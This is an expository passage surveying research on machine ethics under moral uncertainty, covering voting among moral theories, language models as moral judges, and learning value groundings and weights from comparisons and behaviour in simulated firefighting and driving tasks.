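Nash voting can work better when the agent makes more than one decision. In one experiment, each run contained two trolley problems in a row. The second had a new random X, but the voters got no new budget. They now used less of their budget on the first problem when few people were in danger, so the agent became somewhat sensitive to the stakes.

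But a budget gives voters a reason to outmanoeuvre each other. Suppose utilitarianism has 40% credence and deontology 60%, so they have 40 and 60 points to spend across two decisions. If the deontological voter spends 30 on each, the utilitarian voter can win one decision by putting all 40 points on it. If the deontological voter expects this, it can put 50 points on that decision and 10 on the other, and win both. The utilitarian voter should then move its 40 points to the other decision, and so on, so no pair of fixed plans is stable.

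This may explain why Nash voting was often unstable in training. When Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent two large-man problems in a row, its behaviour kept changing, and they couldn't tell whether a stable equilibrium existed. They trained each agent only once, and in unstable cases they published the snapshot that seemed most representative, so the details of these results are uncertain. They also worry that a voter could steer the agent into situations where rival voters have a lot at stake, to make them use up their budgets. They didn't test this.

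Variance voting has no budget to exhaust, but a theory can still win a vote for one action and then lose the later vote that would have made that action useful. In another grid, the agent must lie to a guard before it can push the large man. Suppose that, after weighting, utilitarianism has 4 votes for pushing, and deontology has 1 vote against lying and 6 against pushing. Ordinary Q-learning estimates each theory's future value as if that theory will make all the later decisions, so utilitarianism casts 4 votes for the lie and beats deontology's 1. Utilitarianism then loses the vote on pushing by 6 to 4, so the agent doesn't push the man and the lie serves no purpose.

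To correct this *illusion of control*, Ecoffet and Lehman train the estimates towards

Wᵢ(s, a, s′) + γᵢ Qᵢ(s′, a′),

where *a*′ is the action that the agent as a whole takes next, not the one theory *i* would prefer. Utilitarianism then has no reason to support a lie that won't lead to a push. With this change, the agent lied without pushing only in rare cases, which Ecoffet and Lehman attribute to unstable training.

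Variance voting can also cycle between choices without settling. Each theory's variance depends on which states the agent visits, and those depend on which theory wins the vote. In one small example, two theories have equal credence and favour different first moves. If the second theory wins, the agent reaches a state where that theory has more at stake than the first. This raises its variance to 1,300, against 1,252 for the other, so its votes become weaker and it loses the vote on the first move. The example is symmetrical, so the same thing then happens to the first theory. An agent that chose between the two moves at random would be stable, but the algorithm always picks a single action.

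### Language models as moral judges

Ecoffet and Lehman wrote their theories' scores by hand, which is easy for a trolley problem and hard for most other situations. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) proposed combining AI models, each based on a normative theory. *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) uses a language model to judge a reinforcement learning agent's actions.

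They first train the agent on its task alone. They then describe its situation in words to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with five different prompts: consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice. Each prompt produces a set of probabilities for which action is best. A formula *f* combines these into a reward, and the agent trains again on

*f*(beliefs) − λ D(π, π₀),

where D measures how far the new policy π has moved from the original policy π₀, and λ sets the penalty for moving.

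The weights in *f* aren't credences. Dubey and colleagues borrow a method for combining readings from several sensors, which gives less weight to a reading that conflicts with the others. This makes sense for thermometers, where the odd one out is probably broken, but a moral theory that disagrees with four others may account for something they leave out. The method also treats agreement as extra evidence. If all five prompts give one action a probability of 0.6 and the only alternative 0.4, the combined probability is 0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵), or about 0.88. That increase would be reasonable if the five probabilities came from independent sources, but they all come from the same model.

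The result can therefore depend on how finely someone divides up the theories. Ecoffet and Lehman give an example from a different voting system, where a theory's budget equals its credence and casting n votes uses n² of the budget. Utilitarianism, with 60% credence, casts √0.6 ≈ 0.77 votes and beats deontology, which has 40% and casts √0.4 ≈ 0.63. Splitting deontology into two versions with 20% each gives them 2√0.2 ≈ 0.89 votes in total, so they win, though both favour the same option as before. To avoid this, Ecoffet and Lehman give every theory the same budget and multiply its votes by its credence afterwards.

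Dubey and colleagues tested their method in two games. In the first, a robot crosses a room to fetch milk and should comfort crying babies on the way without waking sleeping ones. In the second, a car should avoid collisions, stay in its lane and rescue grandmothers trapped in traffic. These are average results per run from the published version, *AMULED* (2026).

| Training | Crying babies comforted (of 5) | Sleeping babies woken (of 6) | Collisions | Grandmothers rescued |
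|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 4.0 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Hand-written ethical reward | 5.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 19.1 |
| Simulated human feedback | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 9.8 |
| Model told only to be "moral" | 3.4 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| Consequentialist prompt | 4.6 | 0.9 | 8.7 | 6.9 |
| Care prompt | 5.0 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 12.0 |
| Five prompts, simple average | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 12.2 |
| Five prompts, sensor method | 4.9 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 13.6 |

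Using five moral theories worked much better than a general instruction to be moral. In the driving game, it also gave a better balance than the hand-written reward, which gave so much weight to rescues that the car kept crashing. But the sensor method clearly beat the simple average only in the milk game, where the care prompt alone did just as well. The "human" feedback came from programmed rules, so the comparison with it is not evidence about real people.

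The games are also a weak test of moral uncertainty, because comforting babies and rescuing grandmothers are right under any plausible moral theory. The consequentialist prompt led to more collisions than training on the task alone and hardly any more rescues, a result that cannot be justified on consequentialist grounds. The differences between prompts probably reflect GPT-4o-mini's grasp of the game more than the theories themselves. Dubey and colleagues report that the model sometimes noted a sleeping baby to the right, explained that waking the baby would be wrong, and went right anyway because the milk was there. The larger GPT-4o reasoned better about a similar prompt. Dubey and colleagues recommend the method for routine, low-stakes tasks and as a supplement to human feedback.

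Other researchers are working on the language models that act as judges. *MoralReason* (2025) trains models to apply a named theory to new dilemmas, using 680 ambiguous scenarios with separate utilitarian, deontological and virtue-based reasoning. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues address language models' tendency to be overconfident about moral dilemmas, and find that making the models less certain brings their judgements closer to people's. Overconfidence matters for Dubey and colleagues' method, which treats the model's stated probabilities as accurate.

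### Where the credences come from

All the voting rules treat credences as given. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest the credences could come from the designer's own beliefs or from a survey. They also show how to train an agent for many credences at once, so a designer can change them later without retraining. The designer still has to decide which credences to use. A survey measures how popular a theory is, not how likely it is to be true. Fairness between people with different priorities is a separate problem.

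Szabo and Modgil treat credences as shares of a population and argue that they should also depend on the situation. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a hospital in a blockaded country can save either an unconscious patient in the right-hand room or a stock of scarce insulin in the left-hand room. Suppose 60% of people favour utilitarianism and 40% favour deontology. The robot has little time to predict how long the blockade will last, so its utilitarian case for saving the insulin is unreliable. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply utilitarianism's credence by 0.1 for the left-hand room only and rescale, which leaves 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.4) ≈ 13% for utilitarianism and 87% for deontology.

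Giving each action its own credences can produce strange results, as Szabo and Modgil show with two versions of utilitarianism.

| | Credence, left room | Score, left room | Credence, right room | Score, right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The left room scores higher under both theories, but the robot goes right. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when we combine the groups. They don't think it is necessarily a mistake, but it looks like one. Whether the blockade will last is a question of fact, so an unreliable prediction about it isn't evidence that utilitarianism is false. The robot should instead change the probability that the insulin will be needed, and with it utilitarianism's score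 for the left room.

An agent could instead try to learn which theory is right. David Abel and colleagues modelled this in a deliberately absurd problem called "Cake or Death". The agent doesn't know whether it ought to bake a cake for three people or kill them, but it can ask a companion. The reward is 1 for baking if baking is right and 3 for killing if killing is right, so the best policy is to ask first and then do as the companion says. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, point out that in this model, killing three people is morally right if the companion answers "kill". The model represents whether an action is right only as a number and doesn't include any reasons why it might be right or wrong.

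They make a related objection to reinforcement learning in general. An agent hasn't justified its action if its only explanation is that "it maximized the reward". A good justification would cite the particular reasons for and against the action, such as a promise or a person in danger. Voting among theories partly meets this standard, since a designer can check which theories supported an action and how strongly. But the algorithm provides no reason why utilitarianism had 60% of the voting weight.

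*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* lets stakeholders rank the theories, with ties allowed, instead of assigning them numerical credences. A ranking is easier to state than a percentage and needs no common scale. Stakeholders still have to defend the ranking, and if they place one theory strictly above another, they cannot show that they are only slightly more confident in it.

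## Firefighters and route choice: learning what values mean and how an agent weighs them

Designers wrote the rewards in the civility game by hand and chose the credences in the trolley simulation. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues try to learn both kinds of number from people. Their method learns a reward function for each value from experts' comparisons, then uses an agent's behaviour to infer how much weight that agent gives each value. They tested it on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers in Shanghai.

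### Two tasks and their assumptions

In *value grounding learning*, an expert compares pairs of trajectories and judges how much better one serves a given value. A program uses these judgements to learn a reward for each action in each state. It repeats this for every value, and the learned rewards form the reward vector of a MOMDP.

In *value system identification*, the program takes this reward vector and one agent's behaviour and looks for the weights that explain the behaviour. A designer can do either task without the other, for example by getting the groundings from questionnaires and learning only the weights from behaviour.

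The method depends on several assumptions:

- Somebody has already listed and named the relevant values.
- Everyone means the same thing by each value, so one grounding fits all agents.
- How well a trajectory serves a value is the sum of how well its steps serve it.
- An agent's value system is a weighted sum with no negative weights, so an agent may ignore a value but never wants less of it.
- Agents choose rationally by their values, and anything else they care about only breaks ties.

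The fourth assumption rules out a driver with a strict ranking or a threshold. The last assumption is the least plausible for real people, since a driver who makes a detour for lunch violates it unless lunch is one of the listed values.

### Scores from comparisons

The comparisons use the *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If A(τ) is how well trajectory τ serves a value, the model compares τ with another trajectory τ′ by the number

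y = e^A(τ) / (e^A(τ) + e^A(τ′)).

This equals 1 / (1 + e^−(A(τ) − A(τ′))), so *y* depends only on the difference between the two scores. In the drive across town, the city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and the highway −2.1, which gives *y* = 1 / (1 + e^−0.3) ≈ 0.57. On sustainability, the city route scores −2.0 and the highway −1.2, which gives *y* ≈ 0.31. Researchers usually read *y* as the probability that a person will pick τ. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues read it as a graded judgement, where 0.5 means the two trajectories serve the value equally well and a number near 1 means τ serves it much better.

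A neural network then assigns a reward to every step, adds up the rewards along each trajectory and uses the same formula to predict *y*. If its prediction is *p*, training reduces the loss

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

which is smallest when *p* equals *y*. At that point, the difference between the two learned scores equals the difference between the true ones. If a chain of comparisons connects all the trajectories, the learned scores are correct except for a constant added to every one of them. This constant is harmless because it raises or lowers all the totals by the same amount.

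In the best case, where the true reward is a weighted sum of *p* features of each step, the network needs only comparisons among *p* + 1 well-chosen trajectories to determine it. In practice nobody knows in advance whether the reward has this form or which trajectories to choose, so the experiments used thousands of comparisons.

### Why the expert has to say how much better

If the expert says only that the city route is more efficient and the highway more sustainable, the network could learn any efficiency gap that favours the city. For a driver who gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1, the highway truly scores higher by 0.8 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2. If the network learned an efficiency gap of 3 instead of 0.3, the city would score higher by 2 × 3 − 0.8 = 5.2, and the decision would be wrong even though the driver's weights were right. To avoid this, the learned scores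 can differ from the true ones only by a factor that is the same for every value.

Watching an expert's best choices gives even less information. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe an expert who can take actions a, b or c and always takes a. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 fit this behaviour, but 3, 1 and 2 fit it too, so the program can't infer whether b is better than c. This matters once there are two values, because a good compromise is often second best on each of them.

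*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves a similar result for language models. No training method that uses only comparisons of which of two answers is better can always find the model its developer would prefer. A dangerous medical error and a clumsy sentence each count as one loss, so the comparisons don't show which is more urgent to fix.

One way around this is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows that comparisons with mistakes can be more informative than perfect ones. If people err more often when two options are close, in exactly the way the Bradley-Terry model describes, the frequency of their choices reveals the size of the difference, while perfect comparisons reveal only the order. But Whitfill and Slocum point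 out that people almost always prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Both frequencies are close to 100%, so they don't show that the second difference matters far more.

Asking people directly how much better an option is avoids this problem, and it may not take much longer. Whitfill and Slocum had five people state how much they would pay for one answer over another, for more than 25,000 pairs. They reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than picking the better answer. Judging two firefighting missions of 50 steps each is surely harder than judging two answers.

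Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest a less laborious option, in which people rate each trajectory on a scale and the program puts the ratings into the formula. The choice of scale then affects the result. Ratings of 4 and 2 out of 5 give y ≈ 0.88, while ratings of 8 and 4 out of 10 give y ≈ 0.98. If experts rated efficiency out of 10 and sustainability out of 5, a gap in efficiency would count about twice as much as an equivalent gap in sustainability, before anyone had chosen a weight.

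### Weights from visit counts

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward that an observed behaviour maximises. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that the answer is ambiguous, because many rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, since every policy is then equally good. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues reduce the ambiguity by considering only weighted sums of the rewards learned in the first task, so with three values the program has to find three weights.

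They use *maximum-entropy* inverse reinforcement learning, which models the agent as somewhat random. The probability of an action grows exponentially with the reward the agent can expect after taking it, so the agent usually takes good actions and sometimes takes worse ones. The program goes through these steps:

1. Start with arbitrary weights and combine the value rewards into one reward.
2. Compute the somewhat random policy for that reward.
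3. Compute how often this policy takes each action in each state.
4. Compare these counts with the agent's own, adjust the weights and repeat.

Let μ(s, a) be the agent's count for action *a* in state *s*, and μ̂(s, a) the count for the program's current policy. The weight on value *v* changes by

λ Σ (μ(s, a) − μ̂(s, a)) × R_v(s, a),

where the sum covers all states and actions, R_v is the reward for the value and λ is a step size. As with the self-driving car's occupancy measures, the counts times the rewards add up to an average return. So if the agent gets more sustainability on average than the program's policy does, the weight on sustainability goes up.

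We can work through one update using the driver who has weights of 2 on efficiency and 1 on sustainability and always takes the highway. If the program starts with weights of 0.5 each, the weighted total is −1.9 for the city and −1.65 for the highway, so its policy takes the highway 56% of the time. The policy's average returns are −1.97 for efficiency and −1.55 for sustainability, while the driver's are −2.1 and −1.2. The update therefore lowers the weight on efficiency and raises the weight on sustainability, even though this driver cares twice as much about efficiency.

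The update is reasonable given the evidence. Taking the highway shows only that efficiency counts for less than 8/3 times as much as sustainability. The program needs trips with other trade-offs to narrow the range further.

### Professionalism against proximity

The firefighter scenario comes from *Instilling Organisational Values in Firefighters through Simulation-Based Training* (Osman, Rodriguez-Soto and Sabater-Mir, 2025), which proposes training human firefighters in their department's values through simulations. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a simplified high-rise fire with 1,200 states, seven actions and missions of 50 steps. *Professionalism* means following good firefighting practice, and *proximity* means saving as many lives as possible, whatever the consequences.

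| Action | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate people | 1, minus 0.2 per level of fire intensity and 0.1 if knowledge of the building and fire is good | 1 |
| Contain the fire | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Attack the fire with equipment ready | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Attack the fire without it | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Prepare equipment | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Update knowledge | 1 | −0.5 |

The other two actions, going up and down the stairs, score 0. Pointless actions, such as evacuating an empty floor, score −1 on both values, and so does any action that leaves the firefighter incapacitated.

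One of these rewards seems to be wrong. The article explains that evacuating people is less professional when the firefighter knows little about the building, but the formula deducts 0.1 when the firefighter knows it well. A program that learned from comparisons based on this formula would learn the error too, and would still score perfectly when tested against the formula.

The program received 10,000 comparisons for each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues then combined the learned rewards with six sets of weights and checked 1,000 random pairs of trajectories. The learned and true rewards favoured the same trajectory in at least 98.7% of pairs.

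Next, they simulated six agents, ranging from one that gave weight only to proximity to one that gave weight only to professionalism. The program recovered each agent's weights to within 0.002. For example, it estimated weights of 0.4 and 0.6 as 0.401 and 0.601. The weights also visibly affected behaviour. The proximity-only agent averaged 4.25 on professionalism and 3.50 on proximity, while the professionalism-only agent averaged 4.91 and 2.92.

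Two things made the task easier for the program. The simulated firefighters were random in exactly the way the program assumed, so the frequency of each action showed how strongly they preferred it. Skalse and colleagues warn that such results depend heavily on the exact form of the randomness, which people are unlikely to match. The program also received each agent's exact visit counts, computed from its policy. With a real firefighter, it would have to estimate them from a limited number of recorded missions.

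### Three values on the roads of Shanghai

The second environment, Roadworld, is a map of part of Shanghai with 714 road segments. Drivers start in different places and head for one fixed destination. The values are sustainability, comfort and efficiency, which the simulation measures as the negatives of fuel use, discomfort and travel time. Fuel use, discomfort and travel time on a segment are each its length times a number for its road type. These are the numbers for four of the six types.

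| Road type | Fuel | Discomfort | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 12 | 30 | 14.29 |
| Secondary | 9 | 15 | 50 |
| Tertiary | 7 | 8 | 50 |
| Residential | 20 | 1 | 66.67 |

Faster roads count as less comfortable. Residential roads are bad for both fuel use and travel time, so a driver who cares about either has a reason to avoid them.

With 7,000 comparisons per value, the learned groundings agreed with the true ones on 100% of the test pairs. This was a fairly easy task, because the true score for each value was one of the network's three inputs, which were the fuel use, discomfort and travel time of each segment. To learn what sustainability meant, the network only had to identify which input the expert was using.

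The program also learned to drive like each of the ten simulated drivers. Its policy took the same routes as the driver from every starting point, except where routes were equally good. But some of the weights it found were clearly wrong.

### The driver with the wrong weights

The table shows three of the drivers, with weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency. The last column gives the share of random trajectory pairs on which the learned and true value systems agreed.

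| True weights | Learned weights | Driver's average scores | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | −6.798, −8.991, −4.819 | 95.0% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | −6.796, −8.993, −4.819 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | −6.766, −9.061, −4.813 | 97.8% |

The driver in the top row doesn't care about sustainability and cares twice as much about efficiency as about comfort. The program's estimated weights were wrong: they gave some weight to sustainability and roughly equal weight to efficiency and comfort. Its average scores with these weights were still almost the same as the driver's, at −6.795, −8.858 and −4.817. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the small differences to the random choice of starting points and to ties.

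They attribute the misreading to the correlation between fuel use and travel time. On this map, routes that save time usually save fuel too, so weight can move from efficiency to sustainability without changing which route is best. Even in the table's true scores, which involve no learning, a driver who ignores sustainability and one who weighs all three values equally get practically identical averages, so an observer could hardly tell them apart from their trips.

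The update rule makes this worse. Once the program's policy matches the driver's average returns, the weights stop changing, whether or not they are right. The final weights presumably depend on the initial ones.

Besides correlation, another cause is probably that the drivers, unlike the firefighters, always take the best route. Their choices therefore show which route is best but not by how much. Even if a driver's values were uncorrelated, these choices would only narrow the possible weights to a range, and correlation widens that range.

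The error does show up in the last column of the table, which covers random pairs of routes. These pairs include many routes that no sensible driver would take, and the wrong weights gave the wrong preference for about one pair in twenty.

### A hybrid car

Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in use. If the program will only ever drive this car to this destination on these roads, getting the driver's weights wrong does no harm. It can cause problems if the car, the destination or the roads change.

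Suppose a driver can take a highway or slower city streets. The highway scores 5 for fuel, 3 for discomfort and 4 for time, and the streets score 6, 3 and 5, where lower is better. The driver then buys a hybrid car that runs on its battery at low speeds, which reduces the fuel score of the streets from 6 to 1. The table gives the weighted totals for three sets of weights.

| Weights | Highway | Streets, old car | Streets, hybrid | Choice with the hybrid |
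|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: 0, 0.33, 0.67 | −3.67 | −4.34 | −4.34 | Highway |
| Learned: 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | −3.74 | −4.34 | −3.60 | Streets |
| Equal: 1/3 each | −4.00 | −4.67 | −3.00 | Streets |

With the old car, the highway is the best route under all three sets of weights. With the hybrid, the learned weights favour the slower streets for a driver who doesn't care about fuel. Roadworks or a new speed limit could have the same effect by changing how fuel use relates to travel time.

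This weakens the argument that a program with a separate fuel score can easily adapt to a new car. Here the fuel score is up to date, but the decision is still wrong because the weight on fuel was never right.

The damage is limited because Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues allow only weighted sums of known scores. The program can misjudge how much the driver cares about fuel, but it can't learn to reward driving in circles. In a more general setting, where the reward can depend on the state an action leads to, Skalse and colleagues prove that a learned reward can be arbitrarily wrong wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one.

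A remedy is to watch the same person in more than one environment. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that observing one expert in one environment isn't enough to identify a reward, and gives conditions under which observing experts with the same reward in different environments is enough. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that if an agent chooses somewhat randomly, its behaviour in two suitably different environments determines the reward up to a constant. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the learner can pick the environments itself, and the number it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of states.

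In the example, watching the driver use the hybrid would help. A driver who stays on the highway must give efficiency more than four times the weight of sustainability, because the highway saves 1 in time but uses 4 more in fuel. That choice would rule out the learned weights, whose ratio is about 3. But the program gets this evidence only after the car has changed, and by then it may have chosen a route the driver dislikes. Instead, it could ask the driver beforehand about a trip for which the candidate weights would lead to different routes.

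No people took part in either experiment. A formula produced all the comparisons, and simulated agents that met the method's assumptions produced all the behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues expect that real drivers' weights may depend on context. Someone might favour efficiency in general but sustainability in densely populated areas, and a single set of weights can't represent both preferences.

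### Preferences that aren't values

A program could predict every choice a person makes without having learned their values. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that choices also reflect impulse, addiction, fashion and social pressure, and that these can't be told apart from values using a record of choices alone. If someone puts their career before their relationships, the choice looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from pressure. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) had already objected to treating human preferences as the basis for alignment.

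In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values and 79% neither defined nor described values.

The objection applies to the assumption that agents choose by their values and that everything else only breaks ties. Suppose a driver takes the fastest route every day because their employer punishes lateness. The program includes only three values, so it will infer that the driver cares about efficiency. A driver who avoids fast roads out of fear after an accident will seem to care about comfort, since fast roads count as uncomfortable.

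There is some evidence that learners pick the wrong explanation when two fit equally well. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gave language models up to 40 examples of a user's choices in which a value always came with a superficial feature. For example, the user might always choose a formally worded option that avoids harm over an informally worded one that promotes justice. The models then had to predict whether the user would choose an informally worded option that avoids harm or a formally worded one that promotes justice. On average, nine models followed the value only 30% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Telling them to follow the underlying value helped somewhat, but they stayed below 50%.

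These models were given examples in a prompt, which is quite different from fitting three weights, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do. Their method can't treat formal language as a value, because formal language isn't on its list. But when the motive for a choice is missing from the list, the method still attributes the choice to whichever listed values fit best.

The best reply is that the method learns what values mean from experts, not from drivers' choices. The experts compare trips on sustainability alone, so a driver's fears and deadlines can't affect what sustainability means. Edelman and colleagues themselves note that nobody can learn a person's values from comparisons without already having some idea of what values are, because there are endlessly many comparisons to choose from. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues start with named values and ask about each one separately, which supplies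 part of what a bare list of preferences lacks. Each weight is also tied to a named value, so a driver who sees a high weight on efficiency can answer that it reflects their employer's priorities. That would be much harder with a single reward learned from all their choices together.

If the experts judge well, this reply works for the groundings but not for the weights, which still come entirely from behaviour. Inspecting the weights helps only if the driver can tell whether a weight of 0.447 is too high, which depends on how the simulation scaled fuel, discomfort and time.

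Edelman and colleagues prefer to ask people about their values. They describe a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues in which a language model interviews people about what they pay attention to in a difficult choice, and participants then judge which values are wiser to follow in which situations. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair. An interview could reveal the strict employer, which no number of recorded trips would. But the interview wouldn't produce weights that a planner can use, and Edelman and colleagues concede that richer models of value like this one are still mostly theoretical.

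## Groups with different priorities: learning several value systems at once

The route-choice program learned a separate set of weights for each driver. Doing this for a whole city would take a lot of data about each person, but a single set for everyone may suit hardly anyone. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, presents a method that learns one grounding for the whole society, a few sets of weights that each represent a group, and a policy for each group. The method still assumes that people largely agree on what their values mean.

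### Coherence, representativeness and conciseness

Suppose that Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev compare four pairs of trips. In each pair, one trip is faster and the other is greener.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster trip's lead on speed | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Greener trip's lead on sustainability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Ana prefers | Faster | Faster | Faster | Faster |
| Ben prefers | Faster | Faster | Faster | Greener |
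| Chloe prefers | Faster | Greener | Greener | Greener |
| Dev prefers | Greener | Greener | Greener | Greener |

Someone who gives speed a weight of *w* and sustainability a weight of 1 − *w* prefers the faster trip in pair 1 if 4*w* > 1 − *w*, or *w* > 0.2. The thresholds for the other pairs are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Speed weights of 0.9 for Ana, 0.7 for Ben, 0.3 for Chloe and 0.1 for Dev fit all their choices.

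The method's three measures all count disagreements. Let the *discordance* dⱼ(≼, ≼′) be the share of person *j*'s comparisons on which the rankings ≼ and ≼′ differ, and let |J| be the number of people.

*Coherence* is how well the shared grounding matches each person's own understanding of a value. For value *v*, it is

1 − (1/|J|) Σⱼ dⱼ(≼ᵥ, ≼ᵥⱼ),

where ≼ᵥ is the shared ranking of trips by *v* and ≼ᵥⱼ is person *j*'s own. Suppose everyone agrees about speed, but Ana thinks that the "greener" trip in pair 4, by electric car, is actually the less sustainable one because of the battery. She disagrees with the shared ranking on one pair in four and the others never do, so the coherence for sustainability is 1 − 0.25/4 ≈ 0.94. Averaged over both values, it is about 0.97.

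*Representativeness* is how well each person's group matches their overall preferences:

1 − (1/|J|) Σⱼ dⱼ(≼_β(j), ≼ⱼ),

where β(j) is the group of person *j*, ≼_β(j) is that group's ranking and ≼ⱼ is the person's own.

*Conciseness* is the smallest discordance between the value systems of any two groups, measured over everyone's comparisons. It is low if two groups are near-duplicates.

The method looks for the most coherent grounding and, given that grounding, for the groups and weights that minimise (1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness).

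| Groups, with their weight on speed | Representativeness | Conciseness | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (0.5) | 0.625 | Undefined | Undefined |
| Ana and Ben (0.7), Chloe and Dev (0.3) | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| Ana and Ben (0.9), Chloe and Dev (0.1) | 0.875 | 1 | 0.063 |
| Each person alone | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

The two middle rows represent people equally well, but the more extreme weights score better because they make the groups look more different. Giving each person their own group also earns a perfect score of 0, although it doesn't describe the society concisely. The score therefore doesn't reliably limit the number of groups, and the researchers also set a maximum.

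### How the program finds the groups

The program, SVSL-P, builds on PbMORL (preference-based multi-objective reinforcement learning), an algorithm by Ni Mu and colleagues. Such methods learn a reward vector and policies from comparisons between trajectories, so nobody has to write the rewards.

Each agent first compares pairs from a fixed set of trajectories. For each pair, the agent says which trajectory serves each value better and which one it prefers overall. The program fits initial rewards, weights and groups to these answers until coherence and representativeness both reach 0.85. It then repeats four steps:

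1. Assign each agent to the group whose value system reproduces most of that agent's overall preferences.
2. Adjust the rewards and weights to fit the answers better, using the Bradley-Terry model. If coherence drops below its best level so far, the penalty for getting a value's meaning wrong goes up.
3. Improve the policy. A single neural network takes both the state and a set of weights as input, so entering a group's weights gives that group's policy.
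4. Let the policy act, then ask a random selection of agents to compare some of the new trajectories.

Suppose the program starts with two groups in the toy society, whose weights on speed are 0.7 and 0.5. Ana and Ben fit the first group better, and Chloe and Dev fit the second better. The second step then lowers the second group's weight on speed, because Chloe and Dev both care more about sustainability than a weight of 0.5 implies.

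The agents say which trajectory is better but not by how much. Their overall preferences supply some of the missing information, as an example from the supplement to *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* shows. An agent ranks three options A, C, B on one value and B, C, A on another, and overall prefers A to B and B to C. Both of these groundings fit the agent's rankings on the separate values:

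| Option | Grounding 1 | Grounding 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| C | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) |

Under grounding 1, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which is the right order. Under grounding 2, any weights that put A above B also put C above B, so no weights give the right order. A program that fixed the grounding before using the overall preferences could choose grounding 2 and then be unable to fit those preferences, so the method learns the grounding and weights together.

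### Firefighters and cars

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues tested the method on simulated societies in two familiar tasks. The firefighter task, here in a smaller version with 400 states, had 15 agents, three for each of five value systems. The car task had 28 agents, two for each of 14 value systems. Every agent gave 200 comparisons per value and 200 overall, and the researchers kept half of these for testing. They ran each method ten times.

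PbMORL doesn't form groups, so the researchers gave it as many evenly spaced sets of weights as there were agents, assigned each agent to the set that fitted best, and dropped the unused sets. They also tested learning from the fixed dataset alone, without the fourth step. In the table, coherence is the average over the values. The largest loss is the most that is lost under any set of weights when the groups' policies are used instead of the best known ones.

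| Task | Method | Groups | Representativeness | Coherence | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | Fixed dataset | 2 | 0.915 | 0.859 | 46.7 |
| Firefighters | PbMORL | 2–4 | 0.922 | 0.892 | 1.24 |
| Firefighters | SVSL-P | 4–5 | **0.968** | **0.959** | **0.17** |
| Car | Fixed dataset | 1–5 | 0.771 | 0.695 | 18.6 |
| Car | PbMORL | 5–9 | 0.890 | 0.761 | 1.78 |
| Car | SVSL-P | 4–6 | **0.908** | **0.839** | **1.52** |

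SVSL-P clearly did best in the firefighter task. In one run, PbMORL found only two groups, one that cared about a single value and one that weighted the two values 43 to 57. Agents who cared only about the other value had no group close to them. SVSL-P found a group at each extreme and two in between.

In the car task, the lead in representativeness was only slightly larger than the typical variation between runs. SVSL-P's coherence score for comfort was also only 0.748, so the meaning it learned contradicted the agents in about a quarter of the comparisons, even though all the simulated agents meant exactly the same thing by comfort.

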